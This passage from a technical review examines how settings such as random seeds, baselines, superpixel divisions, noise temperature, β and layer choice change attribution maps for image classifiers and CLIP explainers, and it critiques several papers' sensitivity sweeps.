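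With Meaningful Perturbation, a larger blur radius made the maps of the ordinary ResNet noisier and sparser, but those of the adversarially trained one smoother and more compact. The number of steps, 300 by default, mattered because the search often failed to converge. For a photograph of a studio couch, Bansal and colleagues found that the ordinary ResNet's mask was stable at step 209, noisy at steps 289, 309 and 319, stable again at 379 and 409, and noisy at 449. On the adversarially trained ResNet, the search converged within about ten steps.

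LIME's maps changed even when only the random seed was different. The correlation between their edge directions stayed high, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the superpixels, because their outlines stay fixed while the scores inside them change. A reader who compares two LIME maps by their general shape could easily miss the difference.

Over the wide range of patch widths, occlusion maps varied more on average than SmoothGrad and Meaningful Perturbation maps. When the patch width changed by only one pixel either way, the occlusion maps were nearly identical, but their localization error, which measures how poorly a map picks out the main object, still varied. Its standard deviation averaged 0.093 for GoogLeNet and 0.118 for ResNet, or about 10 percentage points. The study's main text reports this as about 10 percent of the mean, but the means in the supplement are 0.35 and 0.46,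 so the standard deviation is closer to a quarter of the mean. Insertion scores for the same maps had a standard deviation of only about 0.02.

Thresholding probably explains the difference. Localization tests usually keep the heatmap pixels above some value, draw a box around them and count the image as a hit or a miss. A few pixels crossing that threshold can turn a hit into a miss. If Bansal and colleagues scored their images this way, an average spread of 0.1 means roughly one image in five switched between hit and miss.

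### Spread on one image and spread of the average

Suppose the map of one photograph has an insertion score of 0.6 with the first seed and 0.4 with the second, while the map of another photograph has 0.4 with the first and 0.6 with the second. Each photograph's score depends heavily on the seed, but the average over the two photographs is 0.5 with either seed, so a paper that reported only averages would show no seed effect.

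More generally, the score of image i at value j of a setting can be written as

score(i, j) = mᵢ + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where mᵢ is the image's own average, aⱼ is an effect that all images share, and eᵢⱼ is the remainder, peculiar to that image at that value. For one image, the variance across values of the setting is var(a) + var(e). For the average of N images it is var(a) + var(e)/N, provided that the remainders are independent. With 1,735 images, averaging divides the standard deviation of the remainder by √1735, or about 42. A seed has practically no shared effect, so nearly all of its influence is in the part that averaging removes.

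Bansal and colleagues compared how much different settings affect accuracy and reported that LIME's number of superpixels caused 130.5 times as much variation in insertion scores as its seed. They computed both figures from dataset averages, and averaging cancels much of the seed's variation. The seed's spread was 0.042 to 0.046 on single images, depending on the classifier, but should be about 0.001 for the average. A ratio of 130.5 then implies that the superpixel count's shared effect across images is about 0.14, roughly three times the seed's effect on one image. The superpixel count also has effects that differ between images, so its effect on one image is at least three times the seed's, but that minimum is far below the reported 130.5.

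The same correction changes the results for Meaningful Perturbation. Dividing the reported ratios to the seed by 42 reduces them from 16.6 to 0.4 for the blur radius and from 74 to 1.8 for the number of steps. For a single map, the seed may therefore matter more than the part of the blur radius's effect that is common to all images.

Such ratios also depend on the range of the sweep, since a wider range of superpixel counts would raise the ratio, while seeds have no range to widen. The spread of the average is the relevant measure for comparing explainers on a benchmark, but interpreting the map for one image requires the spread on that image.

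Averaging may also explain an apparent conflict with *MUPAX* (2025), which introduces an explainer of that name. It reports that LIME's performance hardly dropped when the number of masked copies fell from 500 to 100, while Grad-CAM's depended strongly on the layer and on the threshold for turning its map into a mask. It measured performance by a classifier's F1 score, a summary of precision and recall, over a whole test set of masked images. LIME's maps could have changed a good deal from image to image without changing that score. The paper also ranked its own explainer among the more stable ones.

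### Smoothing and adversarial training

Bansal and colleagues found that some explainers meant to make noisy maps cleaner also make different models' maps more alike. They compared SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet with plain gradient maps of the adversarially trained ResNet, which has different weights. As the number of copies rose from 0 to 800, the two sets of maps grew more alike, by up to 1.4 times in SSIM. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, similarly raised the average SSIM between the two models' maps from 0.239 to 0.377. Integrated Gradients maps of the ordinary ResNet also grew more like the adversarially trained ResNet's Gradient × Input maps as the user averaged over more runs.

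Bansal and colleagues conclude that a user could mistake an ordinary classifier for one that resists small changes to the image. This risk is real, but the result also has less worrying explanations. Random noise in either map lowers their similarity, so any procedure that removes noise will tend to raise it. SmoothGrad also explains a smoothed version of the model, and a smoothed ResNet may behave more like the adversarially trained one. An SSIM of 0.377 is also far from 1. However, the result shows that a clean map is poor evidence that the model itself is smooth.

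Adversarially trained models had steadier maps for most settings. Across the four explainers in the accuracy test, their localization, deletion and insertion scores varied 2.4 times less on average than those of ordinary models. Their plain gradients also changed less when Bansal and colleagues added a little random noise to the image. The average Spearman correlation between the gradient maps before and after adding noise was about 36 times that of ordinary models. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for ordinary models must have been below 0.03, so the rankings in their two maps were practically unrelated.

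LIME and wide-range occlusion were exceptions. For occlusion, the SSIM between maps made with different patch widths was 0.82 for the ordinary ResNet and 0.69 for the adversarially trained one, while the two GoogLeNet figures were close. LIME's maps were somewhat steadier for adversarially trained models under SSIM, but not under all three similarity measures. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these models learned to withstand small changes to many pixels, whereas occlusion and LIME black out whole regions. Part of the occlusion result may come from the measure, because the occlusion maps were not stretched to a common range and two faint maps get a high SSIM.

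Adversarial training produces a different model, here 18 or 19 percentage points less accurate, and the steadier map describes that model. It therefore does not help someone who needs to explain an ordinary classifier.

### Three baselines for Integrated Gradients

Bansal and colleagues kept the Integrated Gradients baseline fixed. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied it on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet18 classifier. They compared a black image, an image filled with the average colour, and a blurred copy of the input.

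The test included two variants of Integrated Gradients that replace the straight line from the baseline to the image with another path. Guided Integrated Gradients changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Spectral Integrated Gradients, which Kim and colleagues propose, uses singular value decomposition to break the difference between the image and the baseline into components. It adds the components from largest to smallest, so broad shapes mostly come before fine texture. Its attributions still sum to F(x) − F(x′). The score is insertion minus deletion, so higher is better.

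| Explainer | Black | Average colour | Blurred | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.244 | 0.147 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.292 | 0.078 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.032 |

Replacing the black baseline with a blurred copy of the image nearly doubled the score of ordinary Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey suggest this may be because a straight path from a black image begins with images unlike anything in the training data, where training did not constrain the gradients.

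Kim and colleagues read the last column as evidence that their explainer is robust to the baseline, and its range is the smallest. But its advantage depends heavily on the black baseline, which all three explainers used in the main comparison. Spectral Integrated Gradients led the ordinary version by 0.189 with a black baseline and by 0.010 with a blurred one. With the average colour, Guided Integrated Gradients came first. The ranges describe averages over 500 images, so the map of a single photograph may change much more. The score also depends on its own setting, the fill value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that even for a linear model, this value determines which explainers get the best deletion score.

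Spectral Integrated Gradients adds another setting, the overlap ω, which controls how much the components' arrivals overlap. At ω = 1 the path becomes the straight line of ordinary Integrated Gradients. Kim and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.6 on three datasets and three classifiers and found little change between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.6 the score dropped in eight of the nine combinations. For pet photographs and ResNet18 it fell from 0.518 at ω = 0.5 to 0.363. They attribute the drop to the path becoming too straight, but this cannot fully explain it, because the straight path scored higher, at 0.379.

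They also tested whether to explain a classifier's logits, which are its raw scores for each class, or the probabilities computed from them. Explaining the logit instead of the probability lowered the result in all nine combinations, by 0.129 on average. That is a large effect for a choice that many papers mention only in passing. The drop may be partly due to the test, which tracks the model's confidence and so favors maps that explain the probability.

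### The temperature in entropy-regularized Integrated Gradients

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, swept a setting over six orders of magnitude. Their explainer follows the path from the baseline to the image and, at every step, divides the change in the output among the pixels:

ERIGᵢ = ∫ wᵢ dF, with wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

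Here gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i, and τ is the temperature. Suppose two pixels have gradients of 2 and 1. At τ = 0.1, the first gets almost all of the change. At τ = 3 the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and at τ = 1000 they are 0.501 and 0.499.

Myana and colleagues varied τ from 0.001 to 1,000 on ResNet101 and two vision transformers, ViT-Base and EVA-02. Scores on removal tests and localization peaked near τ = 3. Small changes to the image altered the maps a lot when τ was below that value, but the maps soon became stable as τ rose above it. A separate measure of noise in the maps kept improving as τ increased.

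The best temperature by the noise measure is therefore infinite, which gives every pixel the same share and makes the map a uniform grey. Myana and colleagues recognise this problem and advise against using noise or stability measures alone.

It also affects how to read their headline result, an average 47-fold gain in stability over the next-best explainer. Some of their stability measures record the absolute change in the map, which favours an explainer that spreads small scores over many pixels. For ResNet101, the gain over the next-best explainer is more than 100-fold on one such measure. On the measure that divides by the size of the map, the gain is about 12-fold, which is still large. On removal tests, the explainer's average lead was 0.44 percent.

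The effect of a temperature of 3 depends on the scale of the model's output. Doubling the output quadruples every gᵢ², so τ = 3 then acts as 0.75 did before. Myana and colleagues found 3 effective across several classifiers but say that the best value can vary with the architecture. Their theory shows the direction of τ's effect but does not provide a value for τ, because it involves constants that are generally intractable for deep networks.

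They also tried twelve baselines on EVA-02 and ResNet101. The removal scores for single-colour baselines stayed within 4 percent of one another, a much smaller effect than Kim and colleagues found for ordinary Integrated Gradients. The two studies used different classifiers and scores, but the formula may also explain the smaller effect. It does not multiply by the distance between pixel and baseline, so a black pixel can get a positive score from a black baseline.

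The effects of other baselines depended on the classifier, so a baseline that works well on one may not work well on another. Uniform noise raised the insertion score by 4.5 percent on EVA-02 but cut the overlap with the object by 31 percent. On ResNet101, it lowered the insertion score by 7 percent but gave the best overlap of all twelve baselines. Gaussian noise cut the overlap by three quarters on EVA-02 and had almost no effect on ResNet101.

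### How LIME divides the image

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) were not promoting an explainer of their own in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, which is an advantage of their sweep. They applied LIME to a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents and examined three classes it often confuses: invoices, budgets and forms. They varied the number of masked copies from 100 to 8,000 and divided the pages in nine ways. Some divisions used Quickshift or SLIC, which are standard superpixel algorithms for photographs. Others used a plain grid, boxes around text found by character-recognition software, or both. They measured stability as the average Spearman correlation between repeated runs with different random copies, and fit as R², the share of the variation in the model's output that LIME's linear model reproduces.

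| Division of the page | Stability | Fit | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and 1 × 1 grid | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
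| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that divisions suited to documents give more stable and more faithful maps. The table supports this for the text boxes, which had the best insertion and deletion scores. The text boxes also revealed that the classifier used printed identification codes as a shortcut, which superpixels often hid. These codes are a known flaw of this dataset.

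Stability seems to depend more on the number of regions than on how well they fit the page. The most stable division was a plain grid of 16 squares, which ignores the content. Adding progressively finer grids to the text boxes steadily lowered stability from 0.875 to 0.615, and the three finest were less stable than SLIC. This is expected from LIME's regression, because hiding a smaller region changes the output less, so the random error in that region's coefficient is larger relative to the coefficient.

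Even the best linear model accounted for only 57 percent of the variation in the classifier's output, so a LIME map can be highly repeatable and still leave out much of what the classifier does.

The fill value also affects LIME's repeatability. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tested two variants of LIME that fill hidden superpixels with realistic generated content, and both were less stable than the original. The paper suggests this is because ordinary LIME always replaces a given superpixel with the same colour, whereas the generated content depends on which other superpixels are hidden. A flat colour is more repeatable but looks less like a photograph, and its stability doesn't show that it is better in other respects.

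### Choosing a value

Researchers still often choose settings by eye. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) used SmoothGrad with 64 copies and σ = 0.15, occlusion with patches 12 pixels wide, and LIME with 32 superpixels, all picked by looking at representative examples. This at least avoids tuning the explainers to the test later used to score them.

Tuning only some of the explainers can distort a comparison. Myana and colleagues swept their own method's temperature but ran SmoothGrad at its prescribed noise level and number of copies. Kim and colleagues swept ω on the same datasets and classifiers as in their main comparison, and kept the other explainers at recommended values. For Blur Integrated Gradients, whose path runs from a blurred image to a sharp one, they set the maximum blur to 35. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) used 10, because the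 default of 50 did worse on every score in its tests. An explainer's ranking may therefore depend on how carefully researchers proposing rival methods tuned it.

Setting the noise level automatically still requires choosing a rule. For SmoothGrad-like noise, *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) raises the noise until the uncertainty of the model's predictions levels off. For each image, *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* looks for the highest noise level at which the model keeps 95 percent of its original score. If uncertainty grows with noise, the first rule will usually select much more noise than the second. Both rules are reproducible, but they lead to explanations of differently smoothed models.

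Picking the value with the best score doesn't help either, because the best value depends on which score is used. In the document sweep, the 4 × 4 grid was the most stable, text boxes alone had the best removal scores, and text boxes with a 1 × 1 grid had the best fit. Myana and colleagues found a similar conflict when they restored the sign of each gradient in their explainer. Overlap with the object improved on all six classifiers (from 0.16 to 0.25 for ResNet101), but insertion scores fell on all six (from 0.49 to 0.31 for ResNet101).

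A sweep can show that a map depends on a setting, such as patch width, if the map changes when only that setting changes. Finding no change is weaker evidence that the map does not depend on the setting, because the sweep may not cover enough values. For example, a sweep of ω that stopped at 0.5 would have made Spectral Integrated Gradients look insensitive to ω. When a setting is part of the question the user is asking, even a complete sweep does not show which value is right. A black image, a uniform grey image and a blurred copy represent three kinds of absence, and the user has to choose between them on other grounds.

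## Sweeps of settings in explainers built for CLIP

Explainers built for CLIP work inside its encoders, so users must choose layers, attention heads or groups of patches, and often also a noise level or a baseline. Most sweeps of these settings come from papers that introduce a new explainer. The most detailed sweep varies β, the compression strength of an information bottleneck.

### How M2IB works

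Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, adapted the information bottleneck to CLIP. Their explainer, M2IB, replaces as much of the image's content as possible with noise while keeping the match with the text high:

1. Run the image through the encoder up to a chosen layer and record the features f of its tokens.
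2. Give every feature a mask value λ between 0 and 1 and replace the feature with z = λf + σ(1 − λ)ε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. With λ = 1 the feature stays intact, and with λ = 0 only noise remains.
3. Run the remaining layers on z and compute the cosine similarity with the text embedding.
4. Adjust the mask by gradient steps to maximise the similarity minus β times the information left in z.
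5. Add up the information left in each patch's features. The total is the patch's attribution.

Information here means the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the noisy feature is from a standard normal one:

KL = ½(λ²f² + s² − 1 − ln s²), with s = σ(1 − λ)

For a feature with f = 2 and σ = 1, this is 0 at λ = 0, 0.82 at λ = 0.5 and 3.43 at λ = 0.9. Raising the mask value λ from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore adds 0.26 to the penalty when β = 0.1 but only 0.026 when β = 0.01, and it improves the objective only if the similarity rises by more than that. A second bottleneck, in the text encoder, produces a map of the words in the same way.

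In M2IB, the user sets β, σ and the layer, and the noise makes the result depend on the random seed as well. Wang and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to its settings. They trained each mask for ten steps on ten copies of the input to stabilise the optimisation.

### Confidence drop and confidence increase

Wang and colleagues scored their maps partly by how well CLIP still matches the pair when only the high-scoring parts remain. For an image, they multiply every pixel by its attribution, so a pixel with a score of 0 turns black. For a text, they keep the top-scoring half of the tokens and replace the others with padding. If oᵢ is the original similarity of pair i and sᵢ the new one, then

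confidence drop = (1/N) Σ max(0, oᵢ − sᵢ)

confidence increase = the share of pairs with sᵢ > oᵢ

A good map has a low drop and a high increase. Papers multiply both by 100. If the similarity of one pair falls from 0.30 to 0.27 and that of another rises from 0.28 to 0.30, the drop is (0.03 + 0)/2 = 0.015, reported as 1.5, and the increase is 1/2, reported as 50.

The image version of confidence drop can improve simply because a map gets broader. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a drop of 0, the best possible score, although it contains no information. Its confidence increase is also 0, which is the worst possible score. Broader maps can't improve the drop this way in the text version, because half of the tokens always remain.

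### The β sweep

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, ran M2IB with 18 values of β on three datasets: Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned images from the web, ImageNet, and Flickr8k, a set of 8,000 photographs with descriptions. The image maps scored as follows, with the confidence drop first and the increase second:

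| β | Conceptual Captions | ImageNet | Flickr8k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.87 / 38.65 | 0.84 / 52.6 | 1.25 / 27.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 / 38.95 | 0.99 / 50.8 | 1.33 / 29.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.12 / 38.4 | 1.20 / 49.8 | 1.47 / 28.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 / 28.4 | 1.90 / 39.9 | 3.02 / 19.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.97 / 23.25 | 2.15 / 35.5 | 3.98 / 14.3 |

Over the whole range, the drop grew by a factor of 2.6 to 3.4. The results worsened mostly above 0.1, the value that Wang and colleagues chose for Conceptual Captions. Between 0.01 and 0.1, the drop grew by 17 to 44 percent, depending on the dataset, and the increase changed by less than three percentage points.

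Wang and colleagues observed that a smaller β enlarges the highlighted area, which may explain some of the better image scores at low β. It cannot explain the text results, because those depend only on which tokens rank in the top half. As β went from 0.01 to 0.9, the text drop rose from 0.98 to 2.99 on Conceptual Captions, from 1.19 to 4.56 on ImageNet and from 1.18 to 3.33 on Flickr8k. On ImageNet, the drop had already doubled by β = 0.1.

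A different score favours a different β. Wang and colleagues had tuned M2IB with ROAR+, a test that fine-tunes CLIP on images whose top-scoring quarter of pixels has been replaced by the average colour. The more this raises CLIP's loss on intact images, the better the map. They tried three values each of β, σ² and the layer. With σ² = 1, the image maps for Conceptual Captions scored:

| Layer | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
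|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.12 | 8.00 | 10.13 |
| 8 | 10.05 | 10.33 | 12.08 |
| 9 | 8.88 | 12.72 | 7.75 |

At layer 9, a β of 0.1 scores clearly better than 0.01 on ROAR+, but 0.01 scores better on confidence drop. The best β also depends on the layer, which can only be seen by varying both.

The grid also gives only weak grounds for choosing one combination. The gap between 12.72 and 12.08 is smaller than the standard error of 0.85 in the paper's main ROAR+ test. On chest X-rays, layer 9 with β = 0.1 and σ² = 1 scored 37.17, and layer 8 with β and σ² both at 0.01 scored 36.99. A user could defend either choice, and the two may produce quite different maps of the same X-ray.

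### A bottleneck without β

Zhu and colleagues proposed the narrowing information bottleneck (NIB) to get rid of both β and the random noise. It multiplies all the features z of one layer by a single number λ and lets λ run from 0 to 1. With S(λz) as the similarity that CLIP computes from the scaled features, the attribution of patch i is

Aᵢ = Σ_c z_ic ∫₀¹ ∂S(λz)/∂(λz_ic) dλ

where c runs over the components of the patch's features. Nothing has to be optimised, so there is no β, and repeated runs give the same map. Attributions can also be negative, which M2IB's cannot.

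NIB's formula is Integrated Gradients applied to a hidden layer, with all-zero features as the baseline. Zhu and colleagues motivate the formula by arguing that a smaller λ lets less information through, but this no longer holds without noise, because dividing λz by λ recovers the original features z exactly for any λ above 0. NIB is better judged as a version of Integrated Gradients, with a baseline that Zhu and colleagues did not vary.

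They did vary the two settings that remain, the layer and the number of steps in the integral. Their confidence drops at ten steps were:

| Layer | Conceptual Captions, image | ImageNet, image | Flickr8k, image | Conceptual Captions, text | ImageNet, text | Flickr8k, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.26 | 1.17 | 2.16 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 2.37 | 1.51 |
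| 4 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 2.63 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 1.29 | 0.99 | 2.42 | 1.20 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.36 | 0.88 | 1.47 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1.29 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.45 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Zhu and colleagues use layer 9 and describe it as generally the best. It is the best layer for text by a wide margin. For images, it has the highest drop of the eight layers on two datasets and the second highest on ImageNet.

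For images, the replacement reduced the dependence on settings, where the worst layer's drop is only 16 to 34 percent above the best layer's, a far smaller difference than β makes in M2IB. The dependence grew for text. On ImageNet, the drop at layer 5 is more than eight times the drop at layer 9, while varying β over its full range changed M2IB's text drop less than fourfold. Conceptual Captions and Flickr8k show the same pattern.

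As in Integrated Gradients, adding steps should make less and less difference, and the image scores follow this pattern. But the text drop kept rising between 5 and 20 steps, from 0.21 to 0.47 on Conceptual Captions, from 0.32 to 0.50 on ImageNet and from 0.38 to 0.83 on Flickr8k. Zhu and colleagues write that more steps slightly improved this score on Conceptual Captions, but a higher drop is worse. The text maps had apparently not converged at the default of ten steps, and a more accurate integral may well score worse than the published results. A user can check convergence by comparing the sum of the attributions with S(z) − S(0).

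The comparison with M2IB also depends on β. Zhu and colleagues report an average gain of 9 percent for images, which matches NIB's average lead over M2IB across the six image scores. M2IB's scores in that comparison are close to those at β = 0.1 in the sweep. Against M2IB at β = 0.01, the same calculation puts NIB about 3 percent behind, because M2IB then has the lower confidence drop on all three datasets. NIB's text drop remains much lower than M2IB's at any β, at least with layer 9.

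### Grad-ECLIP's weights, layers and heads

Grad-ECLIP uses neither noise nor an optimised mask, but its formula, ReLU(Σ_c w_c λᵢ v_ic), still contains several choices. The first is the weight λᵢ of each patch. Zhao and colleagues replace CLIP's softmax with a "loosened" weight that maps the lowest product q · kᵢ to 0 and the highest to 1.

The replacement can change which patch comes first. Take three patches whose products, divided by √d, are 6, 4 and 0, and call Σ_c w_c v_ic the patch's content score:

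| Patch | Content score | Softmax weight | Attribution | Loosened weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

Patch A ranks first with CLIP's softmax weights, and patch B ranks first with the loosened weights. With the softmax weights, the attributions before the ReLU add up to w · o, where o is the attention output. The loosened weights don't preserve this sum, and they are always 0 for the patch with the lowest product, whatever its content.

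Zhao and colleagues compare the softmax version with the loosened one only in pictures, where the softmax version looks much like the raw attention map, but they give figures for removing the weight (λᵢ = 1). Insertion minus deletion fell from 0.137 to 0.118 on ImageNet. On MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, it fell from 0.033 to 0.001 for finding the right image and from 0.051 to −0.009 for finding the right caption. In the localization tests, the highest-scoring point fell on the object in 84 percent of images, down from 89, but overlap with the object's outline improved from 0.29 to 0.33.

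A user can also add up maps from several layers. Zhao and colleagues tested this separately for the two encoders on MS COCO, counting back from the last layer, and again measured insertion minus deletion:

| Layers included | Image map, finding images | Image map, finding captions | Text map, finding images | Text map, finding captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.051 | −0.006 | 0.011 |
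| 2 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.053 |
| 4 | −0.044 | −0.065 | 0.025 | 0.064 |
| 8 | −0.183 | −0.244 | 0.030 | 0.077 |
| 12 | −0.147 | −0.187 | 0.013 | 0.028 |

Zhao and colleagues therefore use one layer for images and eight for text. The image result is surprising because the earlier layers do contribute to CLIP's score. They suggest that these layers contain less semantic information and add noise. Alternatively, the formula may become less accurate further from the output because it treats the later layers as roughly linear. The scores from the sweep do not distinguish between these explanations.

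The third choice concerns attention heads. ViT-B/16 has 12 heads per layer, each with its own softmax, but Grad-ECLIP recomputes the attention as if there were only one. Suppose there are two heads and two patches, A and B, with scaled products of 4 and 0 in the first head and 0 and 3 in the second. The first head then gives 98 percent of its weight to A, and the second gives 95 percent to B. A single head adds the products before the softmax and gives A 67 percent of the weight in every component. The second head's components, which came almost entirely from B, now come mostly from A.

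In Zhao and colleagues' pictures, the single-head maps stay closer to the named object, while the multi-head maps also highlight its surroundings. They therefore prefer a single head. But CLIP runs with 12 heads, so its score may depend on the context in the multi-head maps. The pictures show better localization with a single head, but the paper has no removal test comparing the two versions.

### Depth and cluster count in other explainers

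Nam, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, use attribution to find the words in a caption that do not fit the image. Their explainer, CLIP4DM, multiplies each attention weight A in the text encoder by the gradient of CLIP's score with respect to it, keeps the sign, and averages over heads and over the layers from a start layer l to the last layer L:

R = 1/(L − l + 1) Σₗ (1/H) Σₕ ∇A ⊙ A

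Here H is the number of heads and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The row of R for the end marker gives the word scores, and a word counts as wrong if its score falls below a threshold ε. The start layer is 10 for ViT-B/32 and 22 for the larger ViT-H/14, so both versions use the last three text layers. Nam and colleagues found that using several layers worked better than using only the last one, but they show this only in a graph.

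They tested other parts of the formula on captions in which one object word had been swapped for a wrong one. With ViT-H/14, the lowest-scoring word was the wrong one in 71.6 percent of cases. Using the gradient without the attention weight reduced this to 42.3 percent, while discarding positive gradients reduced it only to about 70 percent. Unlike most tests of attribution maps, this one has a known answer, but even a faithful map would miss the wrong word if that word had little effect on CLIP's score.

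The threshold ε matters a great deal when a caption may contain any number of errors. On prompts for image generators, CLIP4DM found 52 percent of the wrong words with ε at −0.00001, but only 23 percent with ε at −0.00005. The same change raised the share of flagged words that were wrong from 37 to 49 percent.

CLIP Surgery, an explainer that Li and colleagues proposed to clean up similarity maps, alters the attention in CLIP's later layers. Its depth setting determines where the alteration begins. Changing the depth changes the network's computation, so maps made at two depths come from two differently altered networks. CLIP4DM's start layer, by contrast, only determines which weights and gradients to average.

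Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), by Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, has no gradient and no fill value. It sorts the patch embeddings into K clusters of similar patches, blocks attention to one cluster at a time, and records how far CLIP's similarity falls. Every patch in cluster k then receives the score

w_k = Δs_k / Σⱼ Δsⱼ

where Δs_k is the fall for that cluster. Falls of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 give scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The division can misbehave when blocking a cluster raises the similarity: falls of 0.05, −0.04 and 0.01 give 2.5, −2 and 0.5.

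K, the number of clusters, has much the same role as patch size in occlusion. When K = 1 the map is uniform, and when K equals the number of patches, CCI tests each patch alone. Agarwal and colleagues use K = 7. They report in the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* that deletion scores stayed stable from K = 3 to K = 10, again only as a graph. Individual maps may still vary, since splitting a cluster in two can change the score of every patch in it.

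A larger uncertainty is which layers CCI blocks attention in. According to the main paper, it blocks attention in every layer, but according to the supplement, it does so only in the last one. These are different experiments, because if the block applies only in the last layer, information from the hidden patches has already spread to the class token and other patches.

### Which data the defaults came from

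A default looks better than it is if researchers picked it on the same data that they use for the reported scores. Practice varies:

| Explainer | Settings swept with numbers | Shown only in pictures or graphs | Data behind the defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2IB | β, σ², layer | none | 500 separate pairs per dataset |
| NIB | layer, steps | none | ablation on the test data |
| Grad-ECLIP | no spatial weight, number of layers | softmax weight, heads | layers: the MS COCO split used for scoring |
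| CLIP4DM | threshold, parts of the formula | start layer | a development set and part of a training set |
| CCI | none | K | not stated |

In NIB's ablation, the rows for layer 9 and ten steps match the main results exactly, so the ablation and the main comparison used the same data. Zhu and colleagues mention no separate data for tuning. Layer 9 had the lowest text drop on all three datasets and would probably have the lowest on new data too. The comparison with M2IB is still uneven, because NIB's settings were swept on the same measure used to compare the two methods, whereas Wang and colleagues had tuned M2IB with ROAR+.

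The overlap matters little for Grad-ECLIP because six, eight and ten text layers gave nearly the same result (0.028, 0.030 and 0.028 for finding images), so picking the best of them cannot have added much. The layer sweep also did not use ImageNet, on which Zhao and colleagues report their other main results.

None of these papers measures how similar two maps of the same image are at different settings, so the sweeps show only how much the averages vary. Zhu and colleagues argue for removing M2IB's noise because its results vary between runs, but they don't say by how much. Wang and colleagues repeated their tests with ten seeds and found a standard error of 0.01 in M2IB's average confidence drop for images from Conceptual Captions. Grad-CAM, which involves no randomness, had the same standard error, so the figure does not isolate the effect of M2IB's noise.

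## Inspecting and altering CLIP's attention

CLIP's maps are sensitive to settings, and they also often highlight the background instead of the object that the text names. The model may actually rely on the object, in which case the map is wrong and the user needs a different explainer. Or the model may really use the background, in which case the user needs a different model.

### Similarity maps that highlight the background

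Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, drew similarity maps for five CLIP image encoders, two convolutional networks and three vision transformers. Background patches usually matched the object's name better than the object's own patches did. They measured this with a score contrast, in percent:

contrast = average map value on the object − average map value on the background

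Since a similarity map runs from 0 to 1, a contrast of −20 means the background is 0.20 higher than the object on average. Across three sets of photographs with outlined objects, the mean contrast was between −19 and −24 for every encoder.

Overlap with the outline, a more common measure of localization, does not reveal the reversal. When Li and colleagues chose the best threshold for each image, all five encoders scored between 17.3 and 18.0 percent on the VOC 2012 photographs. The scores are probably so close because the best threshold marks nearly the whole image, which makes the overlap equal to the share of the image that the object covers. Replacing every value M in the map with 1 − M raised the overlap for ViT-B/16 from 17.5 to 36.3 percent. The original map therefore does separate the object from the background, but it gives the background the higher values.

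Li and colleagues (2023) compared the contrast of several explainers on ViT-B/16. Bi-Modal combines attention weights with gradients of the score, and pLRP passes the score back through the network layer by layer.

| Explainer | ImageNet-S50 | VOC 2012 | PASCAL Context | COCO 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity map | −18.84 | −19.86 | −16.73 | −23.37 |
| Grad-CAM | −11.05 | −14.51 | −14.68 | −18.91 |
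| Bi-Modal | 6.77 | 6.76 | 3.95 | 7.99 |
| pLRP | 10.33 | 8.88 | 6.24 | 11.22 |
| Reversed similarity map | 16.14 | 18.51 | 18.21 | 22.41 |
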